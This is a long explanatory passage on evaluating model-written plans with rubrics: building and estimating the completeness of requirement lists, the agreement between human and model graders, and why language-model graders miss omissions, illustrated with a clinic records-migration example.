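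Anyone testing a grader needs texts with a known omission. Fox and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to create these by deleting one fact from a complete note, because 574 of the 1,791 facts in their corrected notes appeared in more than one place. A finding might be in the examination section and again in the reasoning behind the diagnosis.

They tried to remove 126 facts completely, and 55 attempts failed their checks. In 29 of these the fact still appeared elsewhere, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally (some failed for both reasons). Others had removed too much, often because the target combined several facts. Removing only the main statement and deliberately leaving a trace worked better, succeeding in 114 of 151 attempts.

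The finished benchmark has 298 notes with a known omission and 202 with an added or altered statement, each paired with a correct version. Most of the model graders that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than chance at spotting the omissions. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary graders fail, but they released the notes, the instructions and every judgment for others to check.

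Locating the facts, making the new deletions, checking them and grading severity cost about $240 in model fees, not counting the extraction of the facts or the researchers' time.

The same difficulty would arise with the clinic. Suppose a tester deletes "request the export from the old supplier" from a good plan, but a later line says "start copying when the old supplier's file arrives". The dependency is still there, and a grader who reports it missing is wrong. The tester has to search the whole plan for other mentions of the deleted step before using the plan.

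The opposite approach is to start with a project that has no known problems and add some. Wild (2026), in *Risikomanagement mit KI*, a German workshop on managing risk with AI, presents a benchmark of this kind. A model writes the records of an imaginary project as 500 short pieces of information, such as messages and notes, which are supposed to be free of risk. The next step plants five risks, one of each type:

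- a risk that somebody mentions outright
- a risk that will arise unless someone acts by a certain date
- a risk that only appears when the reader combines several records
- a risk that requires outside knowledge, such as a launch date on a public holiday
- a risk that the team has since dealt with

The model under test then lists the project's risks, and another model matches that list to the planted risks. One of Wild's sample projects is a bicycle shed due on day 7. On day 2 the builder says the work will take six days, which leaves no contingency time.

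GPT-4o and Mistral Medium both found all five planted risks when they received all the records at once. GPT-4o listed nothing else, but Mistral Medium listed 113 other items. When Mistral Medium searched the records step by step, it again found all five and listed five extras. With so few planted risks, one miss would have lowered recall by 20 percentage points, so the perfect recall scores are weak evidence.

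The main limit of planting is that a project may contain real risks its creators didn't plant. Wild's results table gives Mistral Medium a precision of 1.0 despite its 113 extra risks, while a handout from the same workshop puts precision for this approach at 7% to 15%. If all the extras were mistakes, the model's precision would be 5/118, or 4%. But according to Wild, experts who reviewed such extras judged them to be real. If that holds for all 113, the model was right and the "risk-free" project had over a hundred risks that its creators hadn't intended.

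A list of planted risks can measure how many of them a model finds, but it can't measure precision unless someone reviews the other risks the model reports. It also favors models that are good at finding the kinds of risk the benchmark's designer thought of.

### Lists drafted by a model

A model can also write the list without a source document. In 2025, Ruan and colleagues judged that models could not yet write criteria as good as those from their experts. They also criticized the model-written checklists in WildBench, an earlier benchmark, for missing requirements that only specialists know. For example, lawyers reading a case summary need to know the cause of action, the law it rests on and the remedy sought. A checklist that covered only clarity and completeness could pass a summary that included none of these.

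The list also needs to do more than name the right topics. The 11 models that Ruan and colleagues tested wrote something about more than 67% of the required points, but when a grader compared the content with the experts' answers, the best model scored only 26.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. These models are old, and newer ones would do better, but a drafted list would have the same weakness if it included "covers data export" without specifying what the plan has to establish about it.

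Rubricon, which Tkachenko and colleagues released in October 2026, tries to improve on a single draft. It asks a model for five separate rubrics and tests them on sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model. For each item, it subtracts the weaker model's pass rate from the stronger model's. It keeps the rubric with the highest average difference, then looks for additions in four places:

1. It takes useful items from the four rejected drafts.
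2. It checks that the rubric covers everything in the user's request.
3. It has a model write deliberately bad answers, and adds items for any faults the rubric would miss.
4. It looks for gaps in an answer that already satisfies the whole rubric.

Finally, it removes items that weaker answers pass noticeably more often than stronger answers do, and items that an evasive answer could satisfy. On benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, its scores agreed with the experts' scores about 9% better than the best rival method's did.

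Ranking plans well is easier than listing everything a plan needs. A rubric that omits the old supplier's export could still rank ten plans correctly if the plans that included the export were also better in other ways.

The selection step could work against such items. If every model omits the export, the strong and weak models both score zero on it, so the difference is zero and including the item lowers the draft's average. The item may return from the rejected drafts, but the method gives no credit for finding items that all the sample answers missed, which are the most valuable ones on the list for the clinic.

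### Estimating what the list lacks

The overlap between two independent lists can give a rough idea of how many items are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one expert names 12 risks to the clinic's move and another names 10, with 6 in common. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The first expert found 6 of the second expert's 10, or 60%. If that is also the share of all risks the first expert found, then 12 is 60% of the total:

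estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

So about four risks are on neither list. Even if the formula's assumptions hold, the true total could, by chance, be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

The main assumption is that a risk found by one expert is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both experts will name the obvious risks, which increases the overlap without showing that either is good at finding the rest, so the estimate comes out too low. Applying the formula only to the other risks, then adding the obvious ones back, shows by how much. If five of the six shared risks were obvious, the experts found 7 and 5 of the rest and shared only 1. That gives 7 × 5 / 1 = 35, plus the five obvious ones, or 40.

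| Shared risks that were obvious | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 24 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 40 |

All four rows fit the same pair of lists. The last row depends on a single shared item and is little better than a guess, but it shows how far off the simple estimate could be.

Other errors make the estimate too high. A doctor and a software engineer may notice different risks because of their training, which reduces the overlap between their lists. The overlap also shrinks if whoever merges the lists counts one shared risk as two because the wording differs. A drop from 6 to 5 raises the estimate to 24. Irrelevant items on either list also raise the estimate, so someone should remove them before counting.

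For the hospital teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures, compared with the 83 they found. It doesn't identify the missing ones, and it leaves out any that neither team could have noticed, which may include omitted doses.

### A procedure for the clinic

These methods have different weaknesses, so a good list uses several of them. For the clinic, the work might go as follows:

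1. **Set the scope.** Write down the exact request, any documents that came with it and the date. Items have to reflect what a planner could have known then.
2. **Get two independent lists.** Ask two practice managers who have moved their records to write down what the plan needs. They shouldn't talk to each other or use a language model.
3. **Estimate the gap.** Remove irrelevant items, match the rest by meaning and apply the formula before adding anything else. Treat the result as a minimum, unless the two managers do very different jobs.
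4. **Add items from documents.** Go through the NHS guide, the old supplier's contract and the records of at least one finished move. Note the source of each item.
5. **Ask a model for several drafts.** This comes after the managers have finished, so that it can't influence them. Keep a suggestion only if someone can explain why the plan needs it.
6. **Show both managers the combined list.** Drop items that neither of them would require. If they still disagree about one after hearing the reasons, give it a low weight.
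7. **Write the pass and fail conditions.** These should follow MA-Bench's rules.
8. **Grade severity.** Two people grade every item separately, using a written guide.
9. **Try the list out.** Grade a plan that worked in practice, then the same plan with the export removed everywhere. If the first plan fails many items, the list may be too strict. If the second one doesn't lose points, a condition is too loose.
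10. **Bring in a held-out reviewer.** This is someone who took no part in the earlier steps and writes a fresh list without seeing the existing one.
11. **Freeze the list.** Give it a version number before grading any plans.

The severity guide can be short:

| Could leaving this out... | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| harm a patient, lose records or delay the move by a month? | 9 | Ask the old supplier for the export |
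| disrupt the clinic's work or make the promised date unreliable? | 5 | Contingency time |
| do neither? | 2 | Name the week of the switch-over |

The two graders might give different grades to the requirement that training finish before the switch-over, because one is thinking of a receptionist who can't book appointments and the other of a doctor who can't find a patient's allergies. Under the rule Fox and colleagues used, the lower grade stands, so the item gets 5 points and the list records the disagreement. If this happens often, the guide needs better examples.

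The held-out reviewer in step 10 tests whether the list is complete. Suppose the list has 20 items and the reviewer names 10 valid ones, 8 of which are already on it. That suggests the list covers about 80% of what a plan needs, or 20 of 25 items. With only 10 items, the true figure could be from about half to well over 90%. Which two items are missing matters more than the percentage. If one of them would get 9 points, the team should go back to step 4. Once the team adds the reviewer's items, it needs a new reviewer for the next test.

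The list will still change, because a plan will eventually include a sensible precaution that nobody had listed. Adding it as a 9-point item would lower the clinic's score from 20/53 to 20/62, or from 0.38 to 0.32, even though its plan hasn't changed. The team should add the new item in version 1.1, note who proposed it and why, and regrade the earlier plans before comparing them with new ones.

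## How well human and model graders agree on whether an item is present

Once the clinic's list is final, a grader decides whether the plan meets each item. Model graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose the item is "switch-over waits for the end of training", but the plan makes switch-over wait only for copying. A model grader marks the item present because training comes earlier in the calendar. It gives the same verdict on a second run, and so does another model.

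Self-consistency is how often a grader repeats its verdict on the same plan. Agreement is how often different graders reach the same verdict. Correctness is how often a verdict correctly describes the plan. To measure correctness, researchers need trusted verdicts to compare against, usually from people who have checked the text and resolved their disagreements.

### Four planners and a model grader

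Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested whether a model could grade MA-Bench's military briefs as a planner would. Four planners with professional military education each graded ten briefs on nineteen items each, giving 190 verdicts per planner. Neither the planners nor the model grader saw the source documents.

The planners' Fleiss kappa was only 0.42. Pairs of planners ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, with an average of 0.43. They split two against two on 26 of the 190 cases, so the researchers compared the candidate graders with the majority on the other 164:

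| Grader | Agreement with the majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, strict instructions | 78% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6, softer instructions | 73% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | 0.34 |

The chosen grader, GPT-5.6 with strict instructions, had a kappa of 0.54 with the planners' majority judgement, while the planners averaged 0.43 with one another. The higher figure doesn't necessarily make the model a better grader than the planners, because a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. Some individual slips cancel out in a majority, and the most contested cases had already been dropped as ties.

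The model did slightly worse than the planners in fairer comparisons. Its average kappa with individual planners was 0.40. The researchers also compared the model and each planner in turn with the majority of the other three planners. Average kappa with that majority was 0.46 for the model and 0.52 for the left-out planner. These figures may still slightly overstate the model's agreement, because the researchers chose the model and its instructions using the same cases.

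Experts in other fields agree more, but not perfectly. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), pairs of experts graded model answers to 101 legal and financial tasks. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each averaged about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54. These are old models, so model graders have for some time been able to agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In a separate check, experts accepted 93.9% of the grading criteria as valid, so experts can endorse a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

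### What the experts' disagreement hides

One possible explanation for the planners' low kappa is that they made careless mistakes. If half the items were present and each planner was independently right 83% of the time, the average kappa between pairs would be about 0.43. The planners would split evenly on about 23 of 190 cases, close to the actual 26, and their majority would be right in 98% of the other cases. Nearly all of the model's disagreements with the majority would then be the model's mistakes.

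The other explanation is that the planners read the pass conditions differently. One might accept "the staff will monitor civilian harm" as a response to a risk, while another might require an action and someone to carry it out. A model that disagrees with the majority may then be applying the minority's reading. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it shows that the model grades roughly as planners do, but not how often either is right.

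*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring correctness. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each pairing one requirement with a research report or a record of an AI system's coding work. Two groups of people independently labeled every case, and agreement between the groups had a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then settled each disagreement by rechecking the evidence.

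That kappa is nearly twice the planners', probably because the researchers removed ambiguous requirements, chose annotators by their accuracy in a pilot and trained them further. The labeling took about 500 hours. Removing ambiguous requirements also means the benchmark leaves out some of the disagreements graders would have over a real list.

Peng and colleagues scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. A grader that passes everything scores 50%. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 94.7%, about the same as the human labelers' 94.5%. On coding records, the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for people. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse against the military planners, so a grader's score on one set of items is a poor guide to its score on another.

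### Penalties and unlisted items

Agreement in the MA-Bench study was lowest on the items that take points away:

| Type of item | Kappa between model and planners' majority |
|---|---|
| Critically important | 0.49 |
| Important | 0.65 |
| Slightly important | 0.83 |
| Recoverable wrong move | 0.37 |
| Critical wrong move | 0.21 |

The planners' majority found critical wrong moves in 9% of cases and the model found them in 45%, a large gap even with only 20 to 51 cases per row. The graders' notes suggest that the wording explains the gap, because "pass" on these items meant that the brief *had* made the mistake. The researchers later corrected thirteen items worded the opposite way from the rest. The model may have reported too many mistakes, or the planners may have ticked the wrong box, so MA-Bench's count of about four wrong moves per brief should be read with some caution.

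Models can also make mistakes on negatively worded criteria. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) describe a criterion that a chatbot's answer meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded an answer made up entirely of questions, correctly explained that it failed, then marked the criterion as met. Repeating the grading probably wouldn't have exposed the error, because Haiku almost never changed its verdicts between runs. It is safer to ask "Does the plan promise a firm finish date before the suppliers have confirmed theirs?" and have a program subtract the points if the answer is yes.

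MA-Bench's answer format creates another risk. The model grades a whole rubric in one request and lists only the failed items, so any item it overlooks counts as passed. The brief may then get credit for a required item it lacks, or lose points for a wrong move it didn't make.

The researchers rejected malformed answers, and no accepted answer listed fewer than 13 items. But if the model omits one item by mistake from an otherwise full list, nobody can tell. A better format would require a verdict on every item and a quotation from the plan for each item marked "present". A program could then confirm that the quoted words are in the plan, and a person could quickly check whether they meet the condition.

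### Why rankings can be stable when verdicts are not

Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded all the MA-Bench briefs and agreed with GPT-5.6 on 84% of verdicts (kappa 0.68). The two graders ranked sixteen models almost identically (rank correlation 0.94). On a smaller set of 216 briefs, Claude Opus 5 also ranked the models similarly to the other two graders (0.94 with GPT-5.6 and 0.89 with Gemini), although it had agreed least with the planners.

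Averaging explains most of this. Suppose a grader gets 80% of verdicts right, with random errors. If one model's briefs really meet 60% of the items and another's meet 50%, the grader will report about 56% and 50%:

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56

0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.50

The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same. Each MA-Bench model has at least 30 briefs and roughly 3,800 verdicts, so a six-point gap is unlikely to reverse by chance.

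A grader that is equally lenient with everyone doesn't change the ranking. Claude gave scores that averaged about 0.09 higher than GPT-5.6's on the same briefs. The ranking was nearly the same with either grader, but their scores aren't interchangeable.

The clinic has only one plan and ten items, so grading errors have little chance to average out. A grader that is right 80% of the time would make two mistakes on average and would get all ten items right only 11% of the time. If it wrongly credited the plan with the missing export, the score would rise by 9/53, or 0.17, and the manager would lose the most useful warning on the list.

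Rankings become unreliable when a grader's errors depend on who wrote the plan. One possible error is self-preference, in which a model favors text from its own family. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested for this by measuring the gap between two graders' scores on text from one grader's own family, then subtracting the gap between their scores on text from all other families. The result ranged from −0.029 to +0.005, so self-preference was negligible. Claude Opus 5 was, if anything, slightly harsh on Claude models. However, no human wrote a brief, so the test can't show whether all three graders prefer AI-written plans to human ones.

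### Partial credit, wording and repeated votes

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared yes-or-no grading with a scale that also allowed "partially satisfied". It measured agreement between models and nine human annotators by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible verdict and averages the results. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no grading but 0.53 to 0.57 with partial credit.

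Part of that drop is automatic, since three options give graders more ways to differ. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026). In that study, an older open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, graded students' science answers. Its kappa with the reference grades was 0.51 when it marked answers correct or incorrect and 0.34 when it sorted them into five categories. If half-finished precautions matter to the clinic, splitting each one into two yes-or-no items is probably better than awarding half points.

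Adding a few short examples to each criterion also helped slightly, raising macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 in tests by Sharma and colleagues. When they had a model expand the wording with its own qualifiers and examples, macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Han and Kim had a model rewrite criteria without adding new ideas and found no detectable change in agreement with people. The harm therefore seems to come more from what the model adds than from having a model edit the text.

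A grader's instructions also matter, and those that help one model can evidently make another less accurate. Peng and colleagues found that models tended either to accept partial evidence as full compliance or to demand things the requirement didn't mention, so they told six models to accept only explicit and complete compliance. On coding records, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest of the six, by 11.8 points. The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to instructions, but the strongest of the six, Kimi K2.6, lost 9.2 points.

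The plan's own wording can also change the verdict. Deng and colleagues altered students' answers in several ways and found that replacing words with synonyms reduced the model's accuracy the most. Some of the synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so some of the model's changed verdicts were correct.

Grading several items in one request saves money but can reduce accuracy. Peng and colleagues found that it had small, mixed effects on research reports. On coding records, which were about seven times as long, every model they tested lost accuracy once a request contained four or five requirements, often by more than ten points. A clinic's plan is short, so grading items together may do little harm, but it would be riskier for a plan with hundreds of pages of attachments.

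Repeating a grading and taking the majority verdict removes some random errors. In RuVerBench, most of the gain came within three to five votes, and further votes added little because they can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Split votes also show which verdicts a person should check. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and set aside the answers on which its verdicts were split. As they raised the required level of agreement, accuracy on yes-or-no grades rose from 77.4% to 81.1%, while the share of answers graded automatically fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

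### Panels that share mistakes

A panel of different models might correct habitual errors that repeated votes from one model can't, but only if the models make different mistakes.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The two types often disagreed with the human labels in the same way. On 84 verdicts where a decision model called Jev was most confident but contradicted the labels, three language models gave Jev's answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A panel's middle verdict was never reliably better than the best single grader's.

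These cases came from graded scales rather than yes-or-no items. People also disagreed with each other about most of Jev's confident errors, so some of those may be reasonable readings. Even so, a panel is a poor substitute for people when its members share a reading that most people reject.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a number on the loss. Across ten model graders, the average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

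equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

At that correlation, a panel of any size would provide less information than five independent graders. Shared errors can also make rankings less reliable. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

Some evidence is more favorable to panels. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. That is still more than chance would produce, since two graders that were each independently wrong on 8% of cases would share about 4% of their combined errors. A panel would probably help more on these tasks than on those Rao and Callison-Burch studied.

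Model graders seem to agree with people more when an item has a verifiable answer. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 model graders with people on texts in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58–66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of that gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Three models are therefore more reliable for checking whether a plan gives a switch-over date than for judging whether its risk planning is adequate.

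Increasing agreement among model graders can hide their disagreement with human experts. Han and Kim used five graders from three companies to find the parts of a rubric that caused the most disagreement, then had a model clarify those parts without using human labels. On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also handles graded scales, but agreement with experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

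This is probably because the editor had to choose a meaning without knowing which one people intended. For example, graders might disagree about "compare old and new records" because the clinic's plan checks only a sample. If a model reworded the item as "compare every record", the graders would agree that the plan fails, even if the practice managers who wrote the item thought a sample was enough. Disagreement among models is a good way to find unclear items, but someone has to ask the managers what they meant.

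### Graders that could not write the plan

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check whether plans matched reference answers. When it graded the same plans three times, the reported success rate for one meeting-planning test varied by 12 percentage points. Working alone, GPT-5-mini had solved only 24% of the meeting problems and 2% of the trip-planning problems. The researchers warn that a grader that cannot solve a task may not be able to tell whether a solution is right.

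GPT-5-mini was much worse at planning trips than meetings, yet its grades for trip plans from the same planner varied by only 2 points. Consistent grades can still be wrong, and the reference answers were also flawed. Some scheduling problems had several valid solutions but only one accepted answer, and the trip answers counted a travel day as time spent in both cities.

A good rubric reduces the planning a grader has to do, because each item contains its own answer. In MA-Bench, GPT-5.6's agreement with the planners (kappa) was 0.53 on items stated in one document and 0.51 on those the brief's author had to infer. Recognizing an inference seems to be much easier than making it. A program should handle checks that require calculation, such as whether seven weeks leaves any buffer or whether a chain of links runs from training to the switch-over.

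### A minimum validation protocol

Before relying on a model grader for many plans, the clinic's evaluators could test it as follows:

1. **Collect the cases.** Take thirty plans by people and several models, and check each one against the ten required items and the penalty for promising a firm finish date. This gives 330 verdicts.
2. **Have two people who know the work grade them separately.** They should see exactly what the model will see. Calculate their kappa before they discuss anything.
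3. **Settle the differences.** A third person can help. If the people still disagree about a case, mark it as disputed and report it separately.
4. **Keep twenty plans for the test.** Use the other ten to choose the model, its instructions and the number of items per request.
5. **Require a verdict on every item.** Each "present" needs a quotation that a program can find in the plan.
6. **Grade each test plan three times.** Report how many verdicts change, and use the majority.
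7. **Report the two kinds of error separately.** One is missing a real omission and the other is reporting a present item as absent. Give the penalty its own figures.
8. **Compare like with like.** Set the model's kappa with each person beside the two people's kappa with each other.
9. **Alter some plans.** Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change a verdict, but deleting the export everywhere should.
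10. **Check for shared errors.** If the evaluators want a panel, they should count how often its members are wrong on the same cases.
11. **Repeat the test** when the model, the instructions or the list changes.

Step 7 matters because a useless grader can still have high overall accuracy. If 80% of the items are present, a grader that passes everything is 80% accurate but finds no omissions. A separate figure for omissions will still be imprecise with only twenty test plans. If those plans contain 60 real omissions and the grader finds 48, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could be from about 68% to 88%. The range would be wider if the mistakes cluster in a few plans.

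This level of agreement may be good enough to rank models over hundreds of plans, but it is too uncertain for approving a single plan, such as the clinic's migration. The manager should personally check all three 9-point items in the clinic's rubric, including any the grader marked present.

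## Finding an omission without a reference list

The manager can check the clinic's three 9-point items because somebody wrote them down first. Most people who ask a language model for a plan have no such list. They have only their request, the plan and perhaps a few attachments. Asking a colleague or another model whether anything is missing works badly, and psychologists had reason to suspect this decades before anyone tried it with a language model.

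### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car that fails to start, then removed whole branches from some copies to see whether readers would account for the missing causes. They give the numbers in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

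The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh box for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each box. Two other groups did the same with only three of the six branches in front of them. The instructions warned everyone that the categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. If readers of a cut-down tree had allowed for what was gone, their figure for "other" would have absorbed the missing branches:

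| Who saw which tree | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| 93 students, full tree | 7.8% | |
| 29 students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students, no battery, fuel or engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics, full tree | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students mostly spread the missing share over the branches they could still see. In the first cut-down tree, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a cut-down tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A plan that names two risks may likewise make a project look safer than one that names ten.

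Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics' results look somewhat better than that, since they moved 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students with the same tree. However, the groups of mechanics were tiny. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew the subject better were less biased but still adjusted too little.

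It is less clear why people adjust too little. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. Readers may not be able to think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure which box a cause belongs in (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included what matters (credibility).

The answer format may also be partly responsible. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports that people who divide probability among several categories lean toward equal shares. An equal split gives "other" one part in seven on the full tree and one in four on a tree with three branches removed, a rise of 75%. Students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches gave "other" 79% more, so they may not have noticed that anything was missing. Those whose tree lacked the battery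 branch gave it nearly three times as much, perhaps because a flat battery is the first thing most drivers think of.

The students estimated shares, so the experiment doesn't measure how many missing causes they could have named if asked. The result is still a good reason to distrust the question "any other risks?" at the bottom of a form, because a practice manager who has just read four sensible tasks is in much the same position as the students.

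People seem no worse at finding omissions than at finding errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted errors. Language models, by contrast, find the two at very different rates.

### Why models overlook missing text

The simplest test gives a model both the original document and a copy with lines missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. They then asked 14 models to identify the missing lines, a task that a short program could do without error.

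The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. No model scored above 40 on the code. When the researchers inserted stray lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tried scored nearly 99.5. The same three had scored 74, 33 and 30 at finding missing lines.

Fu and colleagues blame attention, the mechanism by which these models work. As a model produces each word, it weighs the pieces of text it has been given and draws on the relevant ones. An inserted line is a piece of text it can weigh. A deleted line leaves nothing there. To test the idea, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap:

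| Model | Average F1 without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 |

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Markers also indicate where to look and how many lines to find, which would help whatever the cause was. Nobody grading a real plan can add the markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

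Models also did worse when *fewer* lines were missing. This is a problem for checking plans, because the plans that most need a careful reader are nearly complete and lack one important thing.

All 14 models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do much better. Fu and colleagues warn that a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can handle omissions in general, because their task supplies the original. The clinic has no original to compare its plan against.

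### Grading clinical notes

The clinical-note benchmark by Fox and colleagues is closer to the clinic's problem. The grader reads a consultation transcript and a note about it, with no complete note for comparison. The main test set has 495 of the benchmark's 500 flawed notes, 293 of them with an omission, and the 112 sound notes they came from.

Fox and colleagues measured graders in two ways. The easier test measures how often a grader scores a flawed note below the sound version of the same note, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. The harder and more realistic test presents notes singly and measures how often the grader flags notes with an omission and how often it flags sound ones. They call a grader usable only if it flags notes with omissions reliably more often than sound notes and flags no more than 10% of the sound ones.

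Eight designs came from combining three choices. The grader checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered once, or eight times with the results combined. Four of the eight show the range:

| Design | Added or altered content | Omissions | Flawed notes flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
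| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

(The third and fourth number columns count only notes with omissions as flawed.)

Across all eight, the figures were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. None of the eight was usable on single notes. The third row shows that a grader told to look for missing information flags problems much more often, but nearly as often in complete notes as in incomplete ones.

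### Remedies that did not work

The three design choices were attempted fixes. Asking about completeness and asking for a score each raised the omission figure by about 0.05 on average. Asking eight times raised it by less.

Fox and colleagues also edited a grader that their company uses in its products. Its instructions contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line didn't help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes the grader caught from 16.4% to 25.6%, without increasing false alarms. This was the best result from any wording change. However, the grader was already flagging 12.1% of sound notes, and it scored only 0.556 on paired notes.

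An optimiser called GEPA then rewrote the instructions. It tried a prompt on examples, used an account of what had gone wrong to write a new version, and kept that version if the score improved. One prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. Another gained almost nothing on new notes. Tuning a grader on a handful of the clinic's plans is likely to produce similarly misleading gains.

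The winning prompt from an earlier run of the optimiser had the grader list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. It scored poorly at the time because the researchers did not let the graders reason before answering, so the model could not write out the list.

### Listing first, then checking

Fox and colleagues had reached the same idea from another direction, since it was how they had built their answer key. They turned it into a grader with four steps:

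1. One call lists the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. Another call removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest.
3. The grader looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. If any critical fact is absent, the note is flagged.

They also changed the optimiser's old prompt to let the model reason. The model does the listing and checking in a single call and returns a score, and a score below 10 counts as a flag.

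| | Separate steps | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score |

Both methods still miss most omissions. If half of 100 notes had an omission, the separate steps would flag about 12 of the flawed notes and one of the sound ones, so a flag is usually right. But a pass is weak evidence that a note is complete, because about 38 of the 86 or so notes that pass would still lack something.

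Most of the gain comes from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. When the researchers gave an ordinary grader the finished list but still asked for one overall score, its result on paired notes rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Separate verdicts on a similar list reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement, though the 0.634 comes from a single run. Splitting the question into broad criteria doesn't have the same effect. A grader that rated several general qualities in turn reached only 0.568 on the main test set. Asking "Does the plan manage its risks?" is therefore probably not much better than asking "Is anything missing?"

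Averaging the verdicts also removes most of their value. Sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On the 47 held-out consultations, flagging notes by their average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same false alarm rate.

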